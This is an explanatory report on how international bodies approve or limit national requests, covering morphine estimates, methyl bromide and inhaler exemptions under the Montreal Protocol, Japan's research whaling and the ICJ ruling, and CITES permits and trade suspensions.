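The preamble to the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) calls narcotic drugs indispensable for relieving pain and says governments must ensure an adequate supply. Critics argue that the controls have made officials so cautious that many patients go without pain relief. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) itself says consumption of morphine and similar painkillers remains heavily concentrated in North America and Europe, while developing countries elsewhere use much less. The UN Information Service's *The deadly proliferation of synthetic drugs is a major threat* (2025) reports that many low-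 and middle-income countries still have trouble getting pain relief to patients.

A country that imports too much morphine can lose its supply for the rest of the year, but a country that orders too little faces no comparable penalty. Each import also needs its own paperwork, which is a heavier burden on a country that buys small amounts.

The Board replies that the world has enough raw material to make these medicines, and that some governments submit estimates that don't reflect their patients' needs. Wars and disasters can also interrupt supply, and the conventions allow simpler controls in emergencies. The Board and the WHO produced the *Guide on estimating requirements for substances under international control* (2012) to help governments improve their estimates. The Board says that in 2025 it trained more than 1,500 officials from 160 countries in how to apply the conventions.

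A low estimate can perpetuate itself. Suppose that 10,000 patients a year each need 60 milligrams of morphine a day for 90 days, or 54 kg in total. If their hospitals used only 5 kg last year and the health ministry repeats that figure as its estimate, the country's accounts will still balance. Doctors who rarely have morphine get little practice in prescribing it, so the next year's consumption will probably be low too.

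The Board is right that the limit itself need not cause a shortage, since a government can raise its estimate at any time. But the Board also confirms the low estimates, and sets estimates for governments that file none. It could publish a higher estimate when it thinks a government has asked for too little. The country could then import more morphine, but someone would still have to pay for it, and doctors would have to be willing to prescribe it.

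## Who may still use a substance banned by the Montreal Protocol?

Once a ban takes effect, a government that still wants to make or import the substance has to ask for an exemption, and the parties agree a quantity for a particular use. Whereas a government can raise its morphine estimate whenever patients need more, the limit for a chemical that damages the ozone layer drops to zero on a fixed date. Developed countries had to give up halons, used in fire extinguishers, by 1994. CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, followed by 1996, and the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005. Developing countries had until 2010 for halons and CFCs and until 2015 for methyl bromide.

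The bans apply to production and to consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A farmer who uses methyl bromide from an old stockpile therefore adds nothing to the country's consumption. The bans also exclude some uses, such as fumigating traded goods to keep pests from crossing borders.

### Essential and critical uses

The parties agreed on the first test in 1992. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. There must also be no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may produce or import the substance only if it has taken every economically feasible step to limit use and emissions, and if existing stocks are not enough.

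Most uses of methyl bromide, such as growing strawberries, would fail this test because society can function without them, so the parties wrote a separate test for it in 1997. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use is critical if going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and growers have no feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances. The country must also have a research programme to develop and introduce substitutes.

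A government seeking an exemption decides for itself whether the market would suffer without it. The reviewers examine only the alternatives, emissions, stocks and research. In an emergency, a government can use up to 20 tonnes after notifying the secretariat, and the parties review the case afterwards.

### How a nomination is reviewed

The first American request took almost two years. In May 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited growers and other users to apply for 2005. Its biologists and economists decided which applications to include, and in February 2003 the government nominated sixteen uses, totaling about 10,000 tonnes, according to the American appeals court ruling *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2006).

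Nominations go to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of experts that advises the parties. Its methyl bromide committee had 18 members from 15 countries in 2024. The committee sends questions to the government and then recommends the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing. If it doesn't have enough information, it can declare itself unable to assess the request and ask for more. The Meeting of the Parties, where every member government has a seat, makes the final decision.

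The committee bases many of its reductions on published assumptions about good practice. Suppose a government wants to treat 1,000 hectares of strawberries with almost pure methyl bromide, at an older commercial rate of 39.2 grams per square metre. It would need 392 tonnes. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) assumes that growers can:

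- cover the soil with plastic film that traps the gas;
- mix methyl bromide with chloropicrin, another fumigant;
- treat only the planted strips, about 67 per cent of the field.

For soil diseases, the limit is then 12.5 grams per square metre:

1,000 hectares × 0.67 × 10,000 m² × 12.5 g = 83.75 tonnes

The committee would cut this request by 79 per cent without questioning whether the growers need methyl bromide at all. It accepts a higher dose if national law requires one or the government can justify it.

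### Inhalers: from thousands of tonnes to none

Asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug into the patient's lungs. In the mid-1990s the inhalers easily passed the essential-use test, because patients needed the medicine and no other propellant was on the market. Exemptions covered thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year.

Patients still needed inhalers, but manufacturers developed alternatives to CFC inhalers. Some replaced the CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone, and others made dry-powder inhalers, which need no propellant. The change took well over a decade because companies had to reformulate each drug and get it approved again. In each round, the panel had to consider which uses no longer qualified as essential. As alternatives reached the market, governments found it harder to justify their requests.

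The exemptions for inhalers ended after 2014. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* lists the decision on essential uses for that year and a separate exemption for a CFC in Russia's aerospace industry. Inhaler makers now have to replace their propellant again, because the HFCs they adopted in place of CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments discussed inhalers with less harmful propellants in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

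### The special meeting of 2004

American strawberry and tomato growers injected methyl bromide into the soil before planting to control pests, weeds and diseases. Governments met in Nairobi in November 2003 but could not agree on the exemptions for 2005. CBS News reported that the American request would have allowed production to rise by nearly 30 per cent just as the ban was due to take effect.

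The parties tried again at a special meeting in Montreal in March 2004. The United States wanted exemptions that lasted several years, and the European Community wanted the amounts to fall every year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) describes the compromise, which set one cap on use and a lower one on new production. American users were allowed 8,942 tonnes, of which companies could newly produce or import 7,659. The remaining 1,283 tonnes had to come from stocks. The exemptions covered only 2005.

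The panel had recommended 1,834 tonnes of methyl bromide for American strawberries and 2,865 for tomatoes, and the parties accepted both figures. The California Strawberry Commission asked for more during the meeting. The methyl bromide committee first seemed to support an increase, but after the European Community objected, the committee said that delegates had misunderstood. In November 2004 the parties added 219 tonnes for strawberries and 11 for tomatoes, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004). They did not raise the American production limit.

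The table also gives the tonnes that the United States nominated and the parties authorised in later years. The percentages are calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Year | Strawberries: nominated | Authorised | Cut | Tomatoes: nominated | Authorised | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2,469 | 2,053 | 17% | 2,876 | 2,876 | 0% |
| 2006 | 1,918 | 1,731 | 10% | 2,845 | 2,476 | 13% |
| 2007 | 1,734 | 1,476 | 15% | 2,334 | 2,065 | 12% |
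| 2008 | 1,605 | 1,350 | 16% | 1,840 | 1,406 | 24% |
| 2009 | 1,337 | 1,269 | 5% | 1,406 | 1,004 | 29% |
| 2010 | 1,103 | 1,007 | 9% | 995 | 738 | 26% |
| 2011 | 1,023 | 813 | 21% | 336 | 293 | 13% |
| 2012 | 754 | 678 | 10% | 54 | 54 | 0% |
| 2013 | 610 | 532 | 13% | 11 | 0 | 100% |
| 2014 | 415 | 415 | 0% | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 374 | 374 | 0% | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 232 | 232 | 0% | – | – | – |

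These figures come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, except the 2005 figure for the tomato exemption. The panel's table lists 738 tonnes for that year, apparently by mistake, since the parties' two decisions add up to 2,876 tonnes. A zero can mean that the parties refused a request or that the government withdrew it.

### Why reviewers could say no

Exemptions lasted one year, so a government that wanted more methyl bromide had to apply again. The committee compared each new request with the last amount the parties had approved. For 2009, for example, the United States requested the same tonnage for tomatoes as its 2008 exemption had allowed, and the parties authorised 29 per cent less.

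The applicant had to show that alternatives would not work. The experts knew what other growers were using and could compare a nomination with those from other countries. The panel advised against exemptions where similar local businesses already used a registered alternative. Meanwhile, the market for alternatives grew. Within a few years, vegetable growers in the south-eastern United States adopted gas-trapping films on more than 20,000 hectares, which let them use smaller doses of substitute fumigants.

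The cuts may make the reviewers look stricter than they were, because governments that expect a cut can ask for more than they need. Even the reduced amounts sometimes exceeded what users needed. The parties authorised 4,393 tonnes for the European Union in 2005, but its users needed only 2,530. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* had set a lower limit of 2,777 tonnes, because alternatives had become more common since member states made their requests. Japan used 547 of its 748 tonnes.

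The decline over several years is better evidence that the system worked. Authorised use on American strawberries fell by 89 per cent between 2005 and 2016. In the last three of those years the parties made no cuts to the American requests, because the United States was already asking for less each time. Reviewers sharply cut some requests from developing countries when the ban began to apply to those countries in 2015. Argentina asked for 245 tonnes that year and received 134.

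For 2005, the parties authorised about 16,050 tonnes of methyl bromide across all developed countries. By 2025 only one exemption was left, which allowed 2.85 tonnes for a Canadian nursery that grows young strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island. The island's government had banned chloropicrin on its own, to protect groundwater, but allowed the nursery to use it mixed with methyl bromide. Annual tests had found neither chemical in the groundwater since 2015. The committee thought chloropicrin could replace methyl bromide if the island allowed it, but accepted that the nursery had no approved fumigant to switch to. The nursery's remaining option was to grow the plants indoors without soil.

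Canada promised not to apply for an exemption for 2026. In June 2025, its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), an article on Farms.com. No exemption for 2026 is known.

### Stockpiles and bargaining

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that growers should use up existing stocks before companies produced more. The EPA refused to disclose the size of the American stockpile when it issued its rule for 2005. It later reported that companies had held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, over a third more than the country's exemption for 2005. The stockpile shrank by 3,020 tonnes in 2005, and the EPA's rule let people without a critical use buy from it.

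The panel answers that a country needs some stocks for emergencies and normal trade. Private companies own the stocks and may be holding them for exempt uses such as quarantine, or for customers abroad. These reasons justify a reserve, but hardly one larger than a year's authorised use. The panel wants better reporting because only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks. It estimates that other countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes.

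Critics also thought governments had bargained over the exemptions. At the 2004 meeting, Brazil said that such large requests challenged the idea of an exception and could undermine developing countries' efforts. A British minister told Parliament that methyl bromide should not be "phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard, 2004). The campaign group PANNA noted that the United States had used 7,674 tonnes in 2002. The parties authorised 9,553 tonnes for 2005, about a quarter more.

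Under the rules, the committee also gave a government the benefit of the doubt when it could not check a claim. The parties approved an increase for Spain's strawberries that the panel had not recommended. Later that year, they agreed to give particular consideration to a government's own figures when the panel had not justified its recommendation (the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2*).

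Defenders can reply that the March 2004 meeting departed from the panel's figures only for Spain. Some flexibility may also have kept the United States in the system long enough for its growers to switch to alternatives. Bargaining probably delayed the phase-out of methyl bromide by some years, but the yearly reviews kept the delay from becoming permanent.

### Do the parties' decisions bind national regulators?

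NRDC challenged the EPA's 2005 rule in court. It argued that the agency had violated the parties' decisions by failing to reduce new production to account for the stockpile, letting people without a critical use buy from the stockpile, and authorising the maximum tonnage without checking whether growers could manage with less.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court first dismissed the case because it considered the risk to NRDC's members trivial. It changed its mind after receiving new information about their lifetime risk of skin cancer. The EPA put the risk of a non-fatal cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000, and the industry put it at 1 in 200,000. These estimates implied two to four cases among NRDC's nearly half a million members, which the court found was enough to let the group sue.

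NRDC still lost. On 29 August 2006 the court held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law'" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the treaty in the United States. The treaty provides for the parties to agree on critical uses but does not set the conditions, which the judges called an "agreement to agree". They reasoned that if later decisions by 189 countries bound American courts, an international body could make American law without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. They regarded the decisions as political commitments, which other governments could enforce by negotiation. The parties had not done so, and had approved the American exemptions for 2006 without apparent complaint about the 2005 rule.

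The ruling did not weaken the ban itself. Congress had written into American law both the treaty and its "adjustments", a type of decision that changes the phase-out dates. Both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. The EPA had kept to the agreed tonnages, so the case did not test what would happen if it exceeded them. Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a separate opinion that the court had not decided whether rulings by an international tribunal would bind the United States. In January 2008 the same court rejected a challenge to the EPA's rule for 2007, according to Wiley Rein (2008), a law firm that represented the industry.

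An American regulator can therefore ignore some of the conditions of an exemption without losing in court. The US government's main reason to respect them is that it will need the other parties' agreement again the following year.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A country could avoid the procedure by staying out of the treaty, but it would lose much of its trade in the banned chemicals. Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires parties to ban both imports of controlled substances, such as CFCs, from non-parties and exports to them. It also provides for restrictions on products that contain these substances, such as refrigerators.

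The restrictions apply to each substance separately. Governments added chemicals through amendments, and a country that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment controls. In 1997, for example, the parties agreed to ban trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted the 1992 amendment covering it.

A non-party can keep trading if the Meeting of the Parties finds that it already complies with the controls and has supplied the data to prove it. In 2012 the parties considered this exception for Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua, which had not yet ratified the 1999 Beijing amendment. The exception means that the trade restrictions mainly put pressure on countries that refuse the controls, rather than on those that are slow to ratify.

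Sixty-six parties had ratified the Beijing amendment by March 2004, and 192 had by October 2013. The trade limits probably helped, as did a fund financed by developed countries, which had paid out more than $1.3 billion by 2004 to help developing countries replace the chemicals. Trade limits cannot stop secret production inside a member country, such as the illegal production of CFC-11 that air measurements later revealed.

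## What happens when states issue the permits themselves?

The 1946 whaling convention and CITES, the convention on wildlife trade, set conditions for permits but leave national governments to issue them. Japan used this power to kill more than 11,600 minke whales in the Antarctic after accepting a ban on commercial whaling. Under CITES, a government that issues bad permits can lose its export markets, because other countries check the permits at their borders.

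### Research whaling during the ban

The members of the International Whaling Commission set catch limits in a schedule attached to the whaling convention. A change to the schedule binds every member that does not object to it in time. In 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection in 1986 after the United States threatened to keep Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds.

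Japan then relied on Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions the government "thinks fit". The usual catch limits do not apply to these whales, and the permit holder may sell the meat. The government must first submit its proposal to the Commission's Scientific Committee, which can comment but cannot block the permit. It must also report each permit to the Commission.

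Governments had issued more than 100 research permits before 1982. After the ban, Japan used such permits for a much longer hunt. It gave its Antarctic permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation created in 1987, for two programmes, JARPA and JARPA II.

| Programme | Planned catch per year | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| JARPA, 1987 to 2005 | At first 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales; soon reduced to 300 minke whales, then raised to 400 from 1995 | More than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years |
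| JARPA II, from 2005: minke whales | 850 | 853 in the first season, about 450 in several later ones, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13 |
| JARPA II: fin whales | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| JARPA II: humpback whales | 50 | None |

JARPA was supposed to estimate the number of minke whales and so help settle the argument over the ban. JARPA II had broader aims, such as modelling how whale species compete for food, but largely repeated JARPA's subjects and methods. Japan launched it in November 2005, a year before the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA.

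The programme produced little science for its size. After it had killed about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it. Both used whales from the feasibility study, and neither addressed the programme's stated objectives.

### How the judges tested JARPA II

Australia sued Japan in the International Court of Justice in 2010, and New Zealand intervened in the case. Japan argued that JARPA II was scientific research and therefore exempt from the catch limits. According to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a summary of the judgment, a government's own opinion cannot settle whether it is killing whales for research. The judges asked two questions:

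1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Where it kills whales, are its design and implementation reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

The judges accepted that JARPA II broadly involved research. Australia wanted a stricter definition of research that required peer review and allowed killing only where no other method would work. The judges did not adopt it and wrote no definition of their own. They agreed that researchers could not get some of the data from living whales. They also allowed Japan to sell the meat to fund the research, but not to kill extra whales to raise money.

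The programme failed because Japan could not justify its numbers:

- JARPA and JARPA II had overlapping objectives, and Japan did not explain why JARPA II needed about twice as many minke whales.
- By Japan's own calculations, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year were too few to provide the information it wanted.
- Experts for both sides agreed that Japan had not been open about how it arrived at 850 minke whales.
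- Japan showed no sign of having studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on methods such as biopsies and satellite tags.

The actual catches made the targets even harder to defend. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 80 per cent of minke whales have some trait, and researchers estimate that share from a random sample of *n* whales. The 95 per cent margin of error is about

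1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

| Whales in the sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 850, the target | ±2.7 percentage points |
| 450, a typical catch | ±3.7 percentage points |
| 103, the catch in 2012–13 | ±7.7 percentage points |

If the research needs a margin of error below three points, most of the yearly catches were too small, but if eight points is enough, Japan could have planned to kill about an eighth as many whales. Combining several seasons would narrow all three margins, but either the catches would still be too small or the target would still be too large. Japan told the Court that it could get meaningful results from far smaller catches, yet it never lowered the target or revised its objectives. The judges concluded that the target was larger than the research reasonably required.

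On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits did not qualify under Article VIII and that Japan had broken the ban. It ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had properly submitted its plans to the Scientific Committee, so Japan had followed the whole review procedure even though the programme broke the convention.

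Judge Hisashi Owada, one of the four who voted against the main ruling, thought the case was mainly about two views of the convention. Australia and New Zealand wanted to interpret it in light of how the world had changed since 1946. Japan saw it as a fishery-management agreement whose basic character was still the same.

The judges tested whether the plan made sense on its own terms, so they did not have to decide what counts as good whale science. But the test also showed Japan how to design a programme that might pass. Australia had asked for a general order against permits that were not for research. The Court considered this unnecessary because the convention already forbade such permits and the Court expected Japan to take account of the judgment.

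### Japan's new programme and its withdrawal

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It then proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. This was 61 per cent below the old target, but more than three times the catch of 2012–13. An expert panel convened by the Whaling Commission found in 2015 that the proposal had not shown a need to kill whales. Japan issued the permits anyway, and its fleet killed 333 whales in each of the next four seasons.

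In October 2015 Japan stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the living resources of the sea, so no state could easily repeat Australia's lawsuit.

In September 2018 the Commission's members voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling. Japan announced in December that it would leave the convention, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. Its whalers began commercial hunting in Japanese waters the next day and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. They caught 294 whales in 2023, most of them Bryde's whales. In 2024 the government also allowed them to hunt fin whales, with a limit of 59 for the year. Japan now sets these limits without seeking approval from any international body.

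### How CITES permits work

CITES has 185 parties and covers more than 40,900 species of animals and plants. It divides them into three lists, called appendices, with different rules for trade:

| List | Species | Papers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix I | Threatened with extinction | An import permit and an export permit; no trade for mainly commercial purposes |
| Appendix II | Could become threatened if trade is not controlled | An export permit; some countries also require an import permit |
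| Appendix III | One country has asked others to help control the trade | An export permit from that country, or proof that the specimen comes from elsewhere |

The ban on commercial trade in Appendix I species has rare exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress.

Each government designates a management authority to issue permits and a scientific authority to advise it (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23 November*, 2025). Before a government permits the export of an Appendix I or II species, its scientific authority must find that the export will not harm the species' survival, and its management authority must be satisfied that the exporter obtained the animal or plant legally. For an Appendix I species, the importing country makes its own assessment and issues its permit first, so neither government can approve the trade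 alone.

A scientific authority can support its finding by limiting exports to what the wild population can replace. Togo, for example, has a yearly quota of 20,000 emperor scorpions, with 8,000 from the wild and 12,000 from ranches. If Togo wants to change the quota, it must explain why the new figure is still cautious. The CITES secretariat and the chair of the convention's Animals Committee must then agree before any trade takes place. An international body therefore approves the quantity in advance, though Togo still issues the individual permits.

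Governments can add a species to Appendix I or II, move it between them, or remove it by a two-thirds vote at the CITES conference. The conference is normally held every two to three years. A government that disagrees with a decision can enter a reservation, which exempts that government from the rules for the species. Delegates last met in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025. They considered 50 proposals and added 77 species, according to IISD's *CITES marks 50th anniversary, grants protection to 77 new species*.

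Several southern African countries wanted looser rules because they considered their wildlife populations healthy. Namibia asked to sell 46 tonnes of ivory from elephants that had died naturally or been culled, and promised to spend the proceeds on conservation and local communities. It also wanted a limited trade in rhino horn. Namibia and three other countries proposed taking southern giraffes off Appendix II. The Mail & Guardian's *UN wildlife summit rejects Southern African proposals on ivory, horn and giraffes* (2025) reported that the conference rejected all of these proposals. Opponents of the giraffe proposal argued that customs officers cannot easily tell the bones and skins of one population from those of another, so traders could pass off parts from threatened giraffes as legal.

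India defeated a European Union proposal to list guggul, a medicinal plant, under CITES, because nobody had fully assessed its population. Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20* also reports that governments raised the convention's budget by 6.98 per cent for 2026 to 2028.

### From a review to a trade suspension

Since each government judges its own exports, CITES has a procedure for checking those judgements, called the Review of Significant Trade. It covers wild specimens of Appendix II species and has four main steps:

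1. The Animals Committee or the Plants Committee, both made up of scientific experts, selects a species and a country with worrying levels of trade.
2. The secretariat asks the country how it concluded that its exports were harmless.
3. If the answer is inadequate, the committee recommends action by a deadline, such as a population survey or a lower export quota.
4. If the country fails to act, the Standing Committee, a group of governments that oversees compliance, can recommend that all parties stop trading in that species with the country.

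On 13 March 2025, suspensions under this review applied to 18 countries and 32 named species, based on a count from CITES's *Parties affected by recommendations to suspend trade* (2025). The species include giant clams in Solomon Islands and a seahorse in Senegal. The notice also lists Haiti, which it marks as a non-party, so countries outside the treaty can be listed too.

The list changes as countries supply new evidence. In July 2026 the Animals Committee advised against suspending Ghana's trade in chameleons and emperor scorpions after Ghana submitted scientific assessments, according to ABC Color's *CITES revisará el comercio de varias especies amenazadas, incluidos tiburones y anguilas* (2026).

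More than 18 countries are under suspension in total, because there are other grounds for stopping trade. For example, CITES (2025) recommended that parties stop all commercial trade in listed species with Lebanon because it lacked a national law to implement the convention.

### Mexico's 17-day suspension

The totoaba is a large fish in the Gulf of California. Its swim bladder sells for high prices in Asia, where people use it in traditional medicine. The gillnets that catch totoaba also drown the vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, and only about ten vaquitas are left. International trade in wild totoaba was already illegal, but Mexico had not stopped the fishing.

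In November 2022 the Standing Committee asked Mexico for a plan to keep illegal fishers and gillnets out of the vaquita's refuge. It set the penalty at the same time: if the secretariat did not consider the plan adequate, it was to announce a suspension. CITES's *Compliance action plan of Mexico on Totoaba* (2023) and CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2023) record what followed:

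| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Mexico sends the secretariat a draft plan |
| 16 February | The secretariat replies with detailed comments |
| 27 February | Mexico submits its final plan, a day before the deadline |
| 27 March | The secretariat finds the plan inadequate and announces the suspension |
| 27 to 30 March | A high-level Mexican delegation works on the plan with the secretariat in Geneva |
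| 7 April | Mexico submits a revised plan |
| 13 April | The secretariat accepts the plan and withdraws the suspension |

The February plan lacked clear deadlines and milestones, so the secretariat could not have monitored it. The Standing Committee had already decided on the penalty, so Mexico had no further vote in which to seek allies. Its foreign ministry complained of "unequal treatment", according to The Canary.

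The suspension covered commercial trade in every CITES-listed species, not just totoaba. The United States began enforcing it the day it was announced, banning commercial imports of these species from Mexico and exports to Mexico, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Commercial trade in CITES species with Mexico now prohibited*. Mexican makers of exotic leather boots had their containers stopped, a former head of the industry's association said in Serma's *CITES lifts restrictions that would affect exotic boots* (2023). These companies had nothing to do with totoaba, but their losses gave the Mexican government a reason to act quickly.

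Mexico was allowed to resume trade in return for a plan rather than results. By November 2026 the secretariat had accepted 92 of the plan's 101 milestones as complete. Mexico asked the Standing Committee to accept the other nine, and the Committee refused. It requested another report before its 2027 meeting but dropped the draft decision's instruction to consider further measures then, according to Excélsior's *Batean a México por no proteger a la vaquita marina*.

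The evidence on Mexico's protection of the vaquita is mixed. According to La Razón's *México mantiene pendientes nueve metas para proteger a la vaquita marina* (2026), a Mexican official told the Committee that researchers had seen vaquita calves and that Mexico had halted the species' decline. But Excélsior's *México llega a CITES presumiendo supuestos avances en protección de vaquita marina* found that a fishing rule of 14 October 2026 had cut the area where gillnets were banned by 86 per cent. Mexico also said that all small boats had satellite trackers, but some boats in the port of San Felipe still lacked them.

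### Do suspensions change conduct?

Suspensions seem to work best when a state can fix the problem by adopting a legal document. Oman's commercial trade in listed species was suspended in February 2024 because its laws did not meet the convention's requirements. Oman adopted another legal instrument, and the secretariat withdrew the suspension on 6 May 2026, according to CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2026). The secretariat could verify the fix by reading the law.

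Laos had to change what happened in its shops and on its wildlife farms, which took longer. The compliance case began in 2016. EIA, a campaign group that investigates wildlife crime, dates the trade suspension to 2022, while UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos* dates it to 2023. In 2025 investigators found 35 shops selling illegal wildlife products in two Laotian cities. According to the investigators' sources, only six or seven were still active by August 2026. The Standing Committee lifted the suspension on 4 November.

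The closures suggest that the pressure had some effect, though shops can reopen or sell in secret. Some conservationists thought the decision premature because Laos had not prosecuted the leaders of the smuggling networks. Laos must also introduce yearly quotas, tracking of individual animals and pre-export inspections before it can resume exporting live captive-bred macaques.

Few researchers have measured the effect of export bans on trade. Foster, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Global seahorse trade defies export bans under CITES action and national legislation*, surveyed traders in Hong Kong, a major market for dried seahorses. The traders said about 95 per cent of the seahorses came from countries that had banned their export. Some of these bans were imposed under national laws, not CITES, and nobody knows how large the trade would have been without the bans. But the finding shows that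 a ban can leave much of the trade in place.

Some suspensions have also lasted so long that they cannot be putting much pressure on the government. Trade in six species from Madagascar and two butterfly species from Solomon Islands has been suspended since January 1995. These suspensions may still protect the species, but a government has little reason to pay for surveys if it would regain only a small trade.

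### False permits, diverted trade and unequal pressure

A customs officer can check whether a permit is genuine but can't easily check whether the information on it is true. Around 2010, Guinea's CITES office issued permits to export more than a hundred chimpanzees to China as captive-bred animals, although Guinea had no facility that bred them. The CITES Standing Committee suspended commercial trade in CITES-listed species with Guinea in 2013, after the chimpanzees had left.

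Exporters of long-tailed macaques, which laboratories use in medical research, have a similar incentive to describe wild monkeys as captive-bred. A female rarely has more than one infant a year, so a farm that has 1,000 adult females and reports 1,200 births probably obtained some of the young elsewhere. Mongabay's *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025) reports that the secretariat found implausibly high birth figures at five of Cambodia's six registered farms. The secretariat asked Cambodia for logbooks of births and deaths, and for genetic tests to confirm parentage.

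In 2022, American prosecutors charged two Cambodian forestry officials and several other people with smuggling wild macaques under false permits. A jury acquitted one of the officials in 2024.

In February 2025 the Standing Committee did not agree to the secretariat's recommendation to suspend Cambodia's macaque exports. *CITES sides with industry*, by the campaign group Rise for Animals, repeats a claim that countries buying the monkeys were largely responsible for blocking the suspension. In October 2026 the secretariat still could not confirm or rule out fraud or corruption in the trade, according to *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade* (Flynn, 2026).

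A suspension can also move the trade to another country. After China stopped exporting laboratory macaques in 2020, buyers turned to Cambodia, while COVID-19 vaccine research was raising demand. If the Committee had stopped Cambodia's exports, some buyers would probably have looked for monkeys in other countries with weak controls.

Critics also object that suspensions mainly affect poor countries. All 18 countries on the March 2025 list are developing countries. This is partly because the review examines wild species, which these countries export but often lack the money and scientists to survey. But the Standing Committee also recommended a suspension against Italy, a richer country, in 1992. Still, Cambodia's case suggests that a country has some protection if powerful buyers depend on its exports, and a small exporter of chameleons has no such buyers.

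### Sei whales under both treaties

Japan issued research permits for the North Pacific as well as the Antarctic. From 2017 its North Pacific programme allowed a catch of 134 sei whales a year, and the Institute of Cetacean Research sold the meat. North Pacific sei whales are in CITES Appendix I, and Japan's reservation for some other sei whale populations does not cover them.

When a ship brings home a whale from the high seas, CITES requires a certificate from the country where the ship lands, because the whale is not imported from another country. That country may not issue a certificate for an Appendix I species if the use will be mainly commercial. The Japanese government thus issued both the research permit and the CITES certificate. The whaling convention allowed it to permit the sale of the meat, but in October 2018 the CITES Standing Committee concluded that Japan had broken the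 rule on commercial use. Japan agreed to stop issuing the certificates while it dealt with the problem.

The Whaling Commission objected to Japan's research permits for three decades without stopping them. It had no penalty to threaten, because the whaling convention leaves each government to punish its own whalers. People in Japan ate the meat, so no importing country had to approve the permits. Other governments can also struggle to find out what a fleet catches. The Soviet Union, for example, concealed much of its catch for decades. CITES, by contrast, could have recommended a suspension of trade with Japan, and other countries' customs services could have enforced it, even against companies that had no connection with whaling.

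Even this threat did not protect sei whales in Japanese waters. When Japan left the whaling convention in 2019, it moved its hunt inside its own 200-mile zone. A whale caught there does not come from the high seas, so it needs no CITES certificate unless someone exports the meat. Japan's first commercial limit for sei whales was 25, compared with 134 a year under the research programme.

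## Why do international approval bodies rarely refuse?

Formal refusals are rare, partly because approval bodies have other ways to hold back an applicant. They cut quantities, ask for more data or leave an application undecided for years. The table compares their records, and a dash marks an unknown figure.

| Body and decision | Applications | Formal refusals | Reductions | Postponed or undecided | Withdrawn |
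|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority: new exploration contracts | At least 34 | None known | None known | 2 postponed, then approved; 2 still open | – |
| Seabed Authority: contract extensions | At least 25 | None known | None known | 1 still open | – |
| ITU: satellite filings | – | 2 known, both of requests for more time | Automatic if a constellation misses a milestone | – | – |
| WHO: prequalification | Over 1,000 in one year | No comparable data published | Does not apply | No comparable data published | No comparable data published |
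| WHO: emergency listing of Ebola and Zika tests | 58 | 48 not listed; formal refusals unknown | Does not apply | – | – |
| WHO: emergency listing of COVID-19 vaccines | – | None known | Does not apply | Sputnik V and others | At least 1 |
| Narcotics Control Board: estimates for 2024 | Over 3,800 approved; the Board set 380 more | – | – | – | – |
| Montreal Protocol: methyl bromide, developed countries, 2005–2024 | About 70,100 tonnes | Unclear | 14% of the tonnage | – | Unclear |
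| Whaling Commission: research permits | Over 100 permits before 1982, then Japan's programmes | No power to refuse | No power to reduce | – | – |
| CITES: export permits | – | National offices decide | Quotas for some species | – | – |

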